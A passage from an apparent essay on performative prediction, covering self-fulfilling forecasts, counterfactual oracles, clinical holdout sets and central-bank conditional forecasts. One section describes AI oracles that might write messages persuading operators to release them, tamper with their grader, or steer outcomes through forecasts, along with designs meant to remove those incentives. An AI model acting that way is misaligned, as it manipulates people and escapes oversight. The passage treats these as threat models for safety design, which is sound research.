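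Perdomo's forecast that passes every test yet explains none of the variation comes from a small example. The forecaster announces a probability p, and the event then happens with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single number is self-consistent. The tests are all those that vary continuously with p, and the forecaster can pass every one by tossing a coin between 0.5 and a number just above it. Her expected squared error is then about 0.25, the worst that any announcement can do here. If she always announced 0, the event would happen 1% of the time and her expected squared error would be 0.01. But 0 isn't self-consistent, since it misses the true probability by one percentage point. Insisting on self-consistency here removes a trivial error but gives up nearly all the available accuracy.

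Later work extends the result to cases where predictions also change x, such as when people alter what they tell a bank because they know how it scores them. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that many ordinary learning methods produce a stable mixture, whatever the distribution map. In a mixture, the forecaster draws one of several models at random each time. The mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture generated.

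A stable mixture of models, chosen from at random, can be much easier to find than a single stable model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a single stable model is easy when predictions affect the data weakly. Just past a threshold of influence, it becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which nobody expects a fast method. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, find a stable mixture at any strength of influence. The number of models they must deploy is roughly the number of model parameters times the logarithm of the required precision. Below the threshold, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

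So a forecaster may be unable to compute a fixed answer but can compute a random one. A random answer is useful to a hospital or a video site, which can average over thousands of similar predictions. It helps little before an election or a bank run, when there is only one announcement and one outcome.

### The map inside the machine

Perdomo's method has no principle for choosing among self-consistent forecasts. In the party example, the version of the algorithm he describes starts by announcing 1, because it forecasts high when its past errors add up to zero, and at the start there are none. Everyone comes, so the error is zero and it keeps announcing 1. If its programmers had made it forecast low when the total was zero, it would have kept announcing 0 and no one would ever have come. In both cases the records would show no errors, and they wouldn't show that the other forecast was available.

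How much of the map from forecasts to outcomes is needed to choose among self-consistent answers depends on the rule. Heitzig's variant that includes every self-consistent number requires the whole curve. His basic rule requires the baseline and, in general, the reactions to ranges as well as to single numbers. Under the three conditions of his theorem, following the curve from the baseline is enough, but checking those conditions requires the rest of the curve.

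An auditor also needs more than the published answer to check that the rule leaves the system nothing to choose. If the founder's oracle estimates her baseline at 0.81 when it is really 0.79, the rule turns that small error into a far more hopeful answer, and an auditor who sees only the published range can't detect the error. The auditor would need the estimates the oracle used to apply the rule, including those for silence and for other announcements.

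## The case for forecasting as if nobody would read it

Heitzig's rule begins with the baseline, which is what would happen if the oracle declined to answer. A forecaster could publish only that number, known as the no-influence forecast. She would then not have to find a self-consistent number or choose among several. Advocates in AI safety also wanted this forecast because a system that is not rewarded for the effects of its answers has no incentive to steer people with them.

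### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

An AI system rewarded for accuracy can earn that reward by predicting events or by causing the events it predicts. As a worst case, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) supposes that an oracle could write a message that would persuade its operators to release it, and that being released would bring it the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove the incentive to write such a message. But if the oracle never received a reward, it would also have no incentive to give useful answers.

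Their solution, the counterfactual oracle, erases a few answers at random:

1. An operator asks about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit. The oracle answers with a number o.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, say with a 1% chance.
3. If the answer survives, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read o.
4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close o was.

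Suppose the reward in step 4 is −(F − o)², a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest answer earns the most on average. Let m be the average value of F when the answer is erased. The oracle's expected reward is then

−0.01 × [ Var(F | erased) + (m − o)² ].

Nobody reads o after an erasure, so o can't affect m or the variance. The oracle can influence only the last term, which is smallest when o = m. The oracle gets no reward for a message that frees it or moves a market, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer. The 1% factor scales the reward without changing the best answer.

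*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a causal graph with two copies of the world. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends entirely on the other.

The erasures have to be random. If the operators erased answers only on quiet trading days, m would be the average for quiet days, and the oracle would forecast those. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restates the design in machine-learning terms, where each erasure selects one case for training. If the system can't predict which cases will be selected, good behaviour in training should carry over to the cases people read.

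The same post lists problems that erasure doesn't solve. For example, training might produce a system that pursues something other than accuracy in the current case. A commenter adds that a capable system might tamper with the grader, since it is a physical machine. The design therefore removes a reward for manipulation but doesn't guarantee that the trained system won't manipulate anyone.

### The company-profit simulation

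Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies whose baseline profits (their profits without any forecast) ranged from 0 to 25. They trained a small neural network to predict the profit of whichever company they asked about, using only the rounds in which the network's forecast was erased. When the public saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a baseline of 6, R(p) = 4.2 + 0.6p.

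| Announcement | Profit that follows | Error |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6 | – |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The counterfactual oracle gives 6, the profit if no forecast is published. Once the public reads that forecast, the profit rises to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5, the solution to p = 4.2 + 0.6p. Publishing 3 has no effect on the profit, but 3 is a bad forecast because the profit is still 6. So a forecast that has no effect (here 3) can differ from a forecast of what happens without a forecast (here 6).

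The network's error fell to zero in the erased rounds but not in the public ones, because it was learning to forecast profits as if nobody would read the forecasts. Even a perfectly trained network would have been wrong in the public rounds, where each company's profit would have been 1.3 times its forecast. The network's squared error would have averaged about 19 across the 26 companies.

This error doesn't matter for some purposes, such as finding out which company will earn most. If the public saw the baseline for every company, all the profits would rise by 30% and their ranking would stay the same. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives its answer. The simulation is less informative about safety, because a network this small had no means of manipulating anyone.

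### The cost of silence

A counterfactual oracle can only learn from outcomes that someone measures. If doctors ask it whether a treatment will work, they must sometimes try the treatment without reading its answer. Each time an answer is erased unread, people lose a forecast that might have helped them.

Medicine has a close equivalent. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that hospitals set aside some patients whose care the risk score does not guide, and update the score using their records, which show the risk without the score's influence. A score updated on patients whose care it had guided could repeat the mistake of the Pittsburgh pneumonia model, which rated asthmatics as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so well.

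A larger holdout set makes the new score more accurate but leaves more patients without the old one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give conditions under which a hospital can find the best size, and demonstrate the method on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Choosing a size is hardest when patients' health depends most on the score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) notes that the more patients would suffer from having no score, the more they would generally suffer from an inaccurate one. Asking for volunteers avoids some ethical problems, but volunteers may differ from other patients, which would bias the new score.

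*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the erasures out of the real world, so nobody has to go without a forecast. The oracle plans its answer inside a model in which people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer to real people. But it must predict how people would respond to a blank screen they never see. Holtman suggests that it learn from occasions when people received an answer to some other question, because that answer told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

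A missing forecast can itself affect what happens, though. If a central bank failed to publish a scheduled forecast, investors might suspect a crisis and behave differently than if they had not expected one. Holtman's use of answers to other questions partly avoids this problem, because the people who saw those answers had no reason to notice that a forecast was missing.

Both designs also fail if people turn to a second oracle when the first is silent. Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the company with a baseline of 6. Each has its answers erased independently, one time in ten, and investors who can't read one oracle's answer rely on the other's. When the first answer is erased, there is a 10% chance that the second is erased too and the profit is 6. Otherwise investors read the second forecast, q, and the profit is 4.2 + 0.6q. The first oracle therefore does best by announcing

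0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (4.2 + 0.6q) = 4.38 + 0.54q.

The second oracle has the same problem, so both settle on about 9.5. That is much closer to the self-consistent 10.5 than to the baseline of 6, although each oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its own answer. If one random draw erased both answers, both oracles would forecast 6. But this requires their owners to cooperate, and competing firms might not know about each other's oracles.

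### Removing the incentive during training

Bengio and colleagues train the predictor in Scientist AI on a fixed set of data instead of using erasures, so nothing that happens after the system releases a prediction can affect that round of training. Developers may add those later events to the data for another round, as ordinary observations, but they may not choose between versions of the predictor by comparing how accurate their released forecasts were. That comparison would favour versions that made their own forecasts come true.

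Bengio and colleagues treat releasing a prediction as an intervention, so the predictor can still estimate what would follow from releasing any number q. The search for a self-consistent answer requires such estimates. Bengio and colleagues suggest including small, deliberately constructed cases of performative prediction in the training data, so that the predictor learns to isolate the effect of its own output. Setting q may change the predictor's estimates of future events but not of past ones. A prediction that investors will read tomorrow can't have caused yesterday's share price, even if both reflect the same facts.

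The predictor could therefore supply a response map. Someone could ask it for the probability of a bank run after each announced probability from 0% to 100%, in one-point steps, and for a baseline probability if the system releases nothing. The scaffold, the code that decides what to release, could then release the baseline, a self-consistent number or the whole table of 102 answers. The predictor's training would be the same in each case.

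Accuracy alone would not stop a predictor from steering outcomes, as one of their examples shows. A marker moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. Its chance of moving right equals the released forecast of that chance, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a system could push the marker towards position 10 by forecasting 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right.

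Bengio and colleagues require a neutral predictor to treat equivalent futures alike. In this example, a predictor that gives a 3/4 chance of moving right at position 4 must give a 3/4 chance of moving left at position −4. The steering system violates this requirement because it forecasts a move to the right at both positions. The requirement still allows a predictor to push the marker towards 0, since 0 is its own mirror image. The ideal predictor that training aims for meets the requirement, but a partly trained one may not.

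For partly trained predictors, Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous one. The limit is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a predictor must make 100 dangerous misjudgments about each of 100 users. If each misjudgment had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But errors in a neural network tend to share causes, so independence is a poor guide to R. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, so the case for safety rests on their reasons for expecting both to be small.

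### When the reader has read the answer

Heitzig objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, an idea he associates with earlier work on Scientist AI, including *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). He argues that the person who asks intends to read the answer, so the premise is false by the time she has it. If the outcome depends on what she believes, the answer describes a situation she is no longer in. The oracle would tell the founder that she has a 40% chance of success, which was true only while she didn't know it. If she and her investors took 40% as her actual chance, it would fall to about 31%.

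This is a good reason not to present the baseline as a forecast of what will happen. It doesn't make the baseline false or useless, because people often want to know what they would be changing. Holtman points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants predictions that won't come true because people act on them.

Suppose a reservoir has a 60% chance of running dry by August if the water company says nothing. For each percentage point of risk the company announces, households save enough water to lower the chance by half a point, so R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. The self-consistent forecast is 40%, because announcing 40% makes the chance 40%. If the company announces the baseline of 60% instead, the forecast is inaccurate but the chance falls to 30%.

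If a company printed only "60%", the reservoir would survive 70% of such summers, and households might eventually decide that the company exaggerates and stop saving water. The company can avoid this by printing one row of a conditional forecast, "60% if households use water as usual". This states the premise, so readers can see that saving water would make it false.

The baseline also lets us measure a forecast's effect. If a reservoir has a 30% chance of running dry after a warning, it may have been fairly safe all along, or the warning may have halved the danger from 60%. We need the baseline to tell which. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail relies on the same kind of comparison. But a company deciding how many water tankers to hire after its warning needs the 30% figure, which it can't work out from the baseline alone.

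## What the predictor must know about causes

To arrive at 30%, the water company has to know how its warning affects households and how households affect the reservoir. Every row of a response map or a conditional forecast requires this kind of knowledge. A forecaster can have it only if there is something definite to know, and "the outcome if we announce p" and "inflation if the interest rate stays where it is" may not have a single value.

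### Observing a high rate and setting one

Consider a central bank that chooses between a low and a high interest rate each year. Half of all years bring a jump in oil prices, which raises inflation. A high rate lowers inflation by two percentage points in either kind of year:

| | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oil-shock year | 6% | 4% |
| Calm year | 3% | 1% |

The bank sees the oil shocks coming and chooses the high rate in 90% of oil-shock years but only 10% of calm ones. Recorded inflation therefore averages 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7% in years with a high rate, and 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3% in years with a low rate. Someone who knew only these averages might conclude that high rates cause inflation.

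If the bank set the high rate every year regardless of oil prices, inflation would average 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5%. With the low rate every year, it would average 4.5%. In the notation for interventions, average inflation is 3.7% given a high rate but 2.5% given do(high rate).

Both numbers are correct, and different people need them. An investor who hears that the bank has raised its rate, and knows nothing else about the year, should expect 3.7%, because the decision is a sign of an oil shock. Someone comparing a policy of permanently high rates with one of permanently low rates needs 2.5% and 4.5%. A conditional forecast headed "inflation if the rate is high" could mean either 3.7% or 2.5%.

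Announcements are ambiguous in the same way as the picnic forecasts. The records show what followed a forecaster's high forecasts in years when she had grounds for them, but a response map also has to cover high forecasts in years when she would never have made them.

If the records also show which years had oil shocks, a researcher can recover the 2.5% by comparing high and low rates within each kind of year, then weighting the two kinds by how common they are. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the bank's choice and inflation. The bank must also not have raised its rate in every oil-shock year, because then the records would contain no evidence of what a low rate does in such years.

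### Routes around the action

Boeken and colleagues note that conditioning on the action is guaranteed to remove the forecast's influence only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. Either condition can fail for interest rates.

A forecast can be self-defeating even when it is conditional on the action, if the action has a cause hidden from the forecaster. For example, the governor of the bank might be the only person who knows whether an oil shock is coming. A forecaster publishes a number h for average inflation in years with a high rate. The governor raises the rate if she knows of a shock, and also whenever h is above 3%, because a figure that high alarms her board. If h is above 3%, she raises the rate every year, and inflation averages 2.5%. If h is 3% or less, she raises it only in oil-shock years,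 when inflation is 4%. Average inflation in high-rate years therefore never matches h, whatever value the forecaster publishes.

(In a causal graph, the high rate is a common effect of the forecast and the oil shock. Learning about a common effect links its causes, as it did for the college applicants who were good at mathematics or music.)

The forecaster can avoid this problem by forecasting inflation under the intervention do(high rate) instead. Average inflation under that intervention is 2.5% whatever she publishes. But once she publishes 2.5%, the governor raises the rate only in oil-shock years, so recorded inflation is 4% whenever the rate is high. A critic would say that her forecasts were 1.5 points too low, although they correctly gave the average under the intervention.

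The other requirement fails when people's expectations affect the outcome directly. Firms set prices partly according to the inflation they expect, which they may take from the published forecast. Suppose that under a high rate, inflation is 1% plus half of what firms expect. If the forecaster puts 3% in the high-rate row, inflation will be 2.5%, and if the forecaster puts 1%, it will be 1.5%. Only a forecast of 2% comes true. Conditioning on the bank's action does not remove the forecast's influence, because inflation still varies with the forecast when the action is the same. The row has its own response map, and the forecaster has to look for a self-consistent value within it.

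She could add expectations to the condition and forecast "2.5% if the rate is high and firms expect 3%". That statement has a definite value, but the bank can't set firms' expectations the way it sets its rate. Expectations also depend on what people think the bank will do in the next two years, which a row about this year's rate leaves out.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a general argument from this, now known as the Lucas critique. Past relationships between policy and the economy reflect how people behaved when they expected the old policy. If the policy changes, people change their expectations and behaviour, so the old relationships may no longer hold. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. But if a government kept inflation permanently high to reduce unemployment, firms might come to expect the inflation and hire no more people than before.

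The Lucas critique applies even if a researcher adjusts perfectly for oil shocks. She could learn exactly what the bank's past rate changes had caused and still not know the effect of a new and lasting policy.

### The same interest-rate path with three different forecasts

Many central banks have published forecasts that assume a particular interest-rate path, for instance that the rate will stay at its current level. Galí (2010), in *Are Central Banks' Projections Meaningful?*, asked whether such a forecast is well defined. He started with the basic New Keynesian model, a standard model in which prices adjust slowly and people look ahead. It has two equations besides the one for policy:

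y_t = E_t[y_{t+1}] − (1/σ)(i_t − E_t[π_{t+1}])

π_t = β E_t[π_{t+1}] + κ y_t + u_t

Here y is the output gap, meaning how far output is above or below its normal level, π is inflation, i is the interest rate and E_t is what people expect in quarter t. In the first equation, people spend less now if the real interest rate (the rate minus expected inflation) is high, and σ determines how strongly they respond. In the second, firms raise prices if they expect inflation, if demand is strong, or if a shock u pushes up their costs. The number β measures how much weight firms give to the future, and κ measures how strongly demand affects prices.

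Galí set β = 0.99, σ = 1 and κ = 0.1, common choices for quarterly models. A cost shock arrives and then halves each quarter, so ρ = 0.5. Normally the bank follows the rule i = φπ with φ = 1.5, so it raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation.

If the bank holds the nominal interest rate fixed whatever happens, a rise in expected inflation lowers the real rate. People then spend more and firms raise prices, so the inflation arrives as expected. With Galí's numbers, any forecast that satisfies both equations will still satisfy them after we add 1 point to annualised inflation this quarter, 0.73 next quarter, 0.54 the quarter after, and so on, and also add 0.69% to output this quarter, then 0.50%, then 0.37%, and so on. The equations also hold if we double these additions or reverse their signs.

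A single interest-rate path is consistent with infinitely many forecasts, each of which would prove true if people expected it. This is the same problem as in the party example, but within one row of a conditional forecast. It doesn't arise under the normal rule, because the bank raises its interest rate by more than inflation rises. When people expect inflation, the real rate therefore goes up, which discourages the spending that would have fulfilled the expectation.

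Economists already knew about this indeterminacy. In an earlier note, Galí (2008), in *Constant Interest Rate Projections without the Curse of Indeterminacy*, had shown that a bank can keep its rate constant and still have a unique forecast, as long as the public believes that it would respond to inflation if inflation departed from that forecast. The 2010 paper compares three rules that all keep the rate on the desired path. For an unchanged rate, which we can write as i = 0 because the model measures everything from its normal level, they are:

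- **Rule I:** i_t = φπ_t + v_t. The bank appears to follow its normal rule, but each quarter it adds a surprise v_t of just the size that keeps the rate where it was. The public expects no further surprises.
- **Rule II:** i_t = γ(π_t + σΔy_t), with γ greater than 1. The bank would raise the rate if inflation plus σ times the change in output were above zero.
- **Rule III:** i_t = γ(π_t + r_{t−1}), with γ again greater than 1. The bank would raise the rate if inflation plus last quarter's real interest rate were above zero.

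Under Rules II and III the bank never has to move its rate. Combining either rule with the definitions of spending or the real rate gives i_t = E_t[i_{t+1}]/γ. If the rate were above zero today, people would have to expect it to rise every quarter without limit. The only path that doesn't explode is zero in every quarter, so the exact size of γ doesn't affect the forecast.

Galí chose the size of the cost shock so that it raises annualised inflation by one point at first under the normal rule. Solving his equations gives these forecasts:

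| | Inflation at once | Inflation a quarter later | Output gap at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal rule (rate rises) | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Rule I (rate unchanged) | 1.15 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Rule II (rate unchanged) | 0.81 | 0.19 | −0.20 |
| Rule III (rate unchanged) | 0.00 | −0.41 | −0.76 |

The last three rows have the same interest-rate path, but inflation a quarter later is positive in two of them and negative in the third. Someone who saw only the interest rate could not tell which rule the bank was following.

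The differences have two sources. Under Rules II and III, people expect the rate to stay unchanged permanently, but the two rules lead to different members of the same infinite family. The gap between their inflation forecasts is 0.81 points at first and 0.59 a quarter later, which is the self-fulfilling addition described above multiplied by 0.81. Rule I differs because people keep expecting the bank to return to its normal rule next quarter.

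To check whether these gaps were peculiar to the two-equation model, Galí repeated the exercise in the Smets-Wouters model, a much larger one estimated on US data, with investment, slowly adjusting wages and seven kinds of shock. He held the rate constant for four of the shocks, those to productivity, investment, firms' price markups and wage markups. The forecasts again differed between rules, often by one percentage point or more. Rules I and II gave similar results only for the price markup shock, and Rule III was still far from both.

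Galí concludes that a bank should condition its forecast on a rule, not on a path, and that it might as well use the rule it actually follows, since that also gives the best overall forecast. The first point is convincing for anyone whose model is as forward-looking as his. The second suits a reader who wants to know what will happen, but a board choosing between policies needs rows for rules it hasn't adopted. Galí's result doesn't prevent a forecaster from supplying those rows, but "if the rate stays at 3%" is an incomplete label for one. The label must also include what the bank would do in circumstances that the forecast implies will never occur.

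### Surprising the public or telling it in advance

Rule I comes from *Modest policy interventions*, in which Leeper and Zha (2003) ask when a forecaster can safely ignore the Lucas critique. They separate the direct effects of a policy change, which occur while people's beliefs about the bank's policy stay the same, from the effects of people revising those beliefs.

In Leeper and Zha's theoretical model, the public sees how fast the money supply grows but not which of two policies produces that growth. Growth averages about 3% a year under one policy and 13% under the other. People start out 98% sure that the low-growth policy is in force. If the central bank then adds a small monetary surprise, two-thirds of a standard deviation, every month for four years, their confidence falls to 4%. This change in beliefs lowers output by nearly 4%, enough to cancel the direct stimulus. If the bank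 instead delivers the same total in four months of enormous surprises, people briefly conclude that policy has changed, then return to their old view. After four years, the change in beliefs has almost no effect on output. Small, persistent surprises can therefore mislead a forecaster more than large, brief ones. When Leeper and Zha made the two policies more alike, to match US data, neither pattern of surprises had much effect through beliefs.

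Their practical test compares the direct effects of a planned change with the usual variation in such effects. If the effects are near or beyond two standard deviations, the change is not "modest" and the forecast may be unreliable. In September 1990 the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was 8.20%. Holding it there for four years fails the test badly, with effects of about 7 standard deviations on output and unemployment and 4.5 on prices.

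Changes lasting four months pass the test and can still matter. Leeper and Zha compared the Federal Reserve's actual interest-rate path from October 1990 with a tighter one that reached 8.95% in November. The tighter path raised the forecast chance of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%. It also raised the chance that inflation would stay below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%.

A forecaster's response map has the same two readings. In the charity example, R(0.7) could be the appeal's chance of success if the newspaper prints 0.7 once, when its usual method would have given 0.4. Donors would take the number as seriously as ever, and the chance would be 0.55. R(0.7) could also be the chance if the newspaper prints 0.7 for every appeal. Donors would soon notice that the number was uninformative, and the chance would stop depending on it. The newspaper therefore can't use a row for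 a single announcement to predict the effect of changing how it forecasts every appeal.

Surprises are an odd assumption for a bank that publishes its plans. In Galí's example, Rule I requires surprises of about −1.7, −0.9 and −0.4 points in successive quarters, and people would eventually notice that they all go the same way. Laséen and Svensson (2009), in *Anticipated Alternative Instrument-Rate Paths in Policy Simulations*, give a method for when the bank announces a path and everyone believes it. They add to the bank's rule a series of departures that people know about from the start, chosen to produce the announced path. At a set date the bank switches to a rule that gives a unique forecast, and people know about the switch too. The forecaster solves for the period after the switch and works backwards.

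In Galí's small model, an announced hold has larger effects than surprises do. If the bank announces that it will hold the rate for four quarters and then return to its normal rule, inflation is 1.53% at once and output is 0.28% above normal. With surprises, inflation is 1.15% and output is 0.13% below normal. With an announced hold of eight quarters, inflation is 1.69%. If the bank instead returns to a stricter rule (φ = 3) after four quarters, inflation is 1.44%.

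Laséen and Svensson accept that their answer is unique only for a given later rule and switching date and is sensitive to both, which is consistent with Galí's result. They also found that long announced paths can produce strange forecasts. If inflation responds strongly to the real interest rate, a higher real rate can lower expected inflation so much that the nominal rate ends up lower. A higher nominal path then requires higher inflation and a lower real rate, so announcing higher rates stimulates the economy. This happened after five or six quarters in one model of the US economy and after about ten in the Swedish central bank's own model. In a model whose people don't look ahead at all, announcing the path made no difference.

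Leeper and Zha's method estimates what happens if the bank departs from its usual behaviour and people think each departure is a one-off. Laséen and Svensson's method estimates what happens if the bank announces a path, people believe it, and they know what comes after it. The second estimate is closer to what a reader of a published forecast wants to know, provided the bank is believable. Laséen and Svensson note that the Swedish central bank's published path has at times been far from credible, and that the first method may then be better. Harrison (2014) argues that announced paths need Leeper and Zha's test too, since an unusual announcement can also change people's beliefs about how the bank makes policy.

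### Working with fewer assumptions

All these answers depend on a model. Economists have long hoped to estimate the effects of a new policy from data instead, using statistical models that describe how several economic series move together and add only a few causal assumptions. *Are policy counterfactuals based on structural VAR's reliable?* tested this approach in New Keynesian models, where the right answer can be calculated, and found that it did not reliably capture the effects of a changed policy rule.

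McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, explain one reason an established method of imitating a new policy rule can fail, and offer a remedy. The method adds a new surprise each quarter, which puts the interest rate where the rule would have put it, but people never expected it to go there. McKay and Wolf instead use several policy shocks that all arrive on the first day. One may change the rate now, while another is news that the rate will change in a year. A researcher who knows the effects of each shock can combine them so that both the actual and the expected rates follow the new rule. She doesn't need to know the equations for spending and prices.

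The method assumes that effects are proportional to the size of the change, and that people care about the bank's rule only because of the interest rates they expect from it. McKay and Wolf also let a rule select among several possible outcomes, so the second assumption is compatible with Rules II and III, which produce the same expected rates but different inflation. Their method finds the outcome when the new rule allows only one. If the new rule is a permanently fixed rate, the method finds the outcome without any self-fulfilling addition. In Galí's example that would be inflation of 1.74%, a fourth answer for the same flat path. Laséen and Svensson's method approaches this answer as the announced hold gets longer.

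A more serious exception arises when the bank knows things the public doesn't. People then look for hints in the bank's decisions, and what they infer from a given interest rate depends on the rule the bank used to set it. McKay and Wolf's method doesn't cover this case. The gap matters for studying forecasts, since people read forecasts largely because the forecaster may know more than they do.

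The method also needs a lot of evidence. To imitate any possible path over 20 quarters, a researcher would need 20 different kinds of policy shock. McKay and Wolf use two in their application, so they choose the combination that comes closest to the desired rule. After a shock to investment, they could closely imitate rules that target output or nominal GDP, a standard inflation-based rule, and a rule that balances inflation against output. They could not closely imitate a fixed interest rate, which many published forecasts assume.

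An easier question is whether a bank could have done better than it did. *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy* (Barnichon and Mesters, 2023) shows how to detect a policy that fails to minimise the bank's losses, using only forecasts of the bank's objectives under that policy and estimates of how those objectives respond to policy shocks. If some shock would have moved the forecasts closer to the bank's goals, the policy was not the best available. Neither the forecasts nor the estimates require a particular model of the economy. *Policy evaluation with sufficient macro statistics* (Barnichon and Mesters, 2026), a later guide to such methods, uses them to assess the European Central Bank's performance from 1999 to 2023.

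How far data can replace models depends on how long the new policy would last. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, find that the policy shocks economists have studied mostly change interest rates for a short time. They take the effects of short-lived changes from the data and use models only to extrapolate to lasting changes. The models hardly changed the answers to two of their three questions: whether policy could have made the post-war US economy steadier, and how the Great Recession would have gone if interest rates could have fallen well below zero.

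The third question was what the Federal Reserve could have done about inflation after the summer of 2021. The statistical projections that Caravello and colleagues estimated for that date showed that inflation would last, so their answer depended on the effects of interest rates far in the future. In models whose firms look fully ahead, the Federal Reserve could have lowered inflation at once by promising higher rates later, with little or no loss of output in the short run. In models whose firms give less weight to the distant future, the promise would have had little effect. The results were almost the same whether the models treated all households as alike or allowed for rich and poor ones. Both assumptions about firms fit the evidence on short-lived rate changes, so the Federal Reserve couldn't have used that evidence to decide which forecast to believe.

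## Learning the map from data

A forecaster sees only the outcomes that follow the announcements she makes. To work out the rest of the response map, she has to try different announcements, assume something about the map's shape, or do both. Most research on how to do this comes from machine learning, where the forecaster is usually an organisation whose model makes separate predictions about thousands of people.

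The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a list of numbers written as θ. For each θ, the distribution map D gives the distribution of data that would result from deploying the model with those parameters. For example, a bank might use the model to predict which borrowers will default. It charges borrowers who look risky more interest, which makes them more likely to default, and other borrowers rearrange their finances to look safer. D(θ) describes the borrowers after these changes.

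### Stable models and optimal models

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly model θ does on a single case z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], where z comes from D(θ).

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own deployment produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster can check stability with her current data. She fits the best model she can to those data and sees whether it beats the one she has deployed. She can't check optimality this way, because her data don't show how other models would do once deployed.

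The two can differ even in the charity example, where R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and the "model" is just the number p that the newspaper announces. If the loss is the squared error, then

PR(p) = (p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)) = 0.2 + 0.1p.

The self-consistent forecast, 0.4, is stable and has a risk of 0.24, but the risk is lowest at p = 0, where it is 0.20. Announcing 0 cuts the appeal's chance of success to 20%, so the forecast is off by 20 percentage points. Its average error is still lower because an appeal that will probably fail is easier to predict.

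Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split such a change into learning, which means fitting current conditions better, and steering, which means moving the data somewhere more predictable. If the newspaper changes its forecast from 0.4 to 0 and the appeal's chance stays at 40%, its average error rises from 0.24 to 0.40. When the chance then drops to 20%, the error falls to 0.20, so the whole improvement comes from steering. A forecast can therefore be "optimal" in this technical sense without being honest or leading to a good result for the charity.

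*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a stable model can even be the worst one available. We can read the formula in its proof as the profit of a share-tipping newsletter. The newsletter recommends a share with strength θ, between −1 and 1, and its readers then move the price by z = 0.75θ. It earns θz and spends θ²/2, so its profit is 0.25θ². Given last month's price move z, the most profitable strength would have been θ = z. If the newsletter adopts that strength each month, it multiplies θ by 0.75 each time and approaches the stable strength of 0, where it earns nothing and any other strength would earn more.

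The effect of retraining depends on how strongly the data react to the model. Suppose that changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε units. Let γ measure how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, and let β measure how much the data affect its slope. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is below γ/β. Miller and colleagues show that, under a further condition on the map, the performative risk is bowl-shaped if ε is at most half that threshold, so going downhill leads to the optimal model. In the newsletter example, γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.75. Retraining therefore converges, but not to the optimal model.

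### Two announcements and a straight line

Now suppose the newspaper doesn't know its response map. It takes a large number of similar appeals, announces 0.2 for a random half of them and 0.6 for the rest, and finds that 30% of the first group succeed and 50% of the second. (It has to choose at random, because otherwise the appeals with better prospects would tend to get the higher forecast.) The slope of a line through these points is

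(0.50 − 0.30) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5,

and the line reaches 0.2 at p = 0, so R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. From two announcements the newspaper has inferred what would follow every other, including the self-consistent forecast of 0.4, which it has never tried.

The estimate needs a fair number of appeals. With 100 appeals in each group, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.17. Announcing forecasts of 0 and 1 instead would reduce it to about 0.06, but the newspaper would be publishing forecasts that nobody there believes.

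Data from more appeals would not reveal a mistake about the map's shape. Suppose a rich patron supports any appeal that the newspaper gives at least a 70% chance of success, and this support raises the appeal's chance by 20 percentage points.

| Announcement | Chance according to the line | True chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 70% | 90% |

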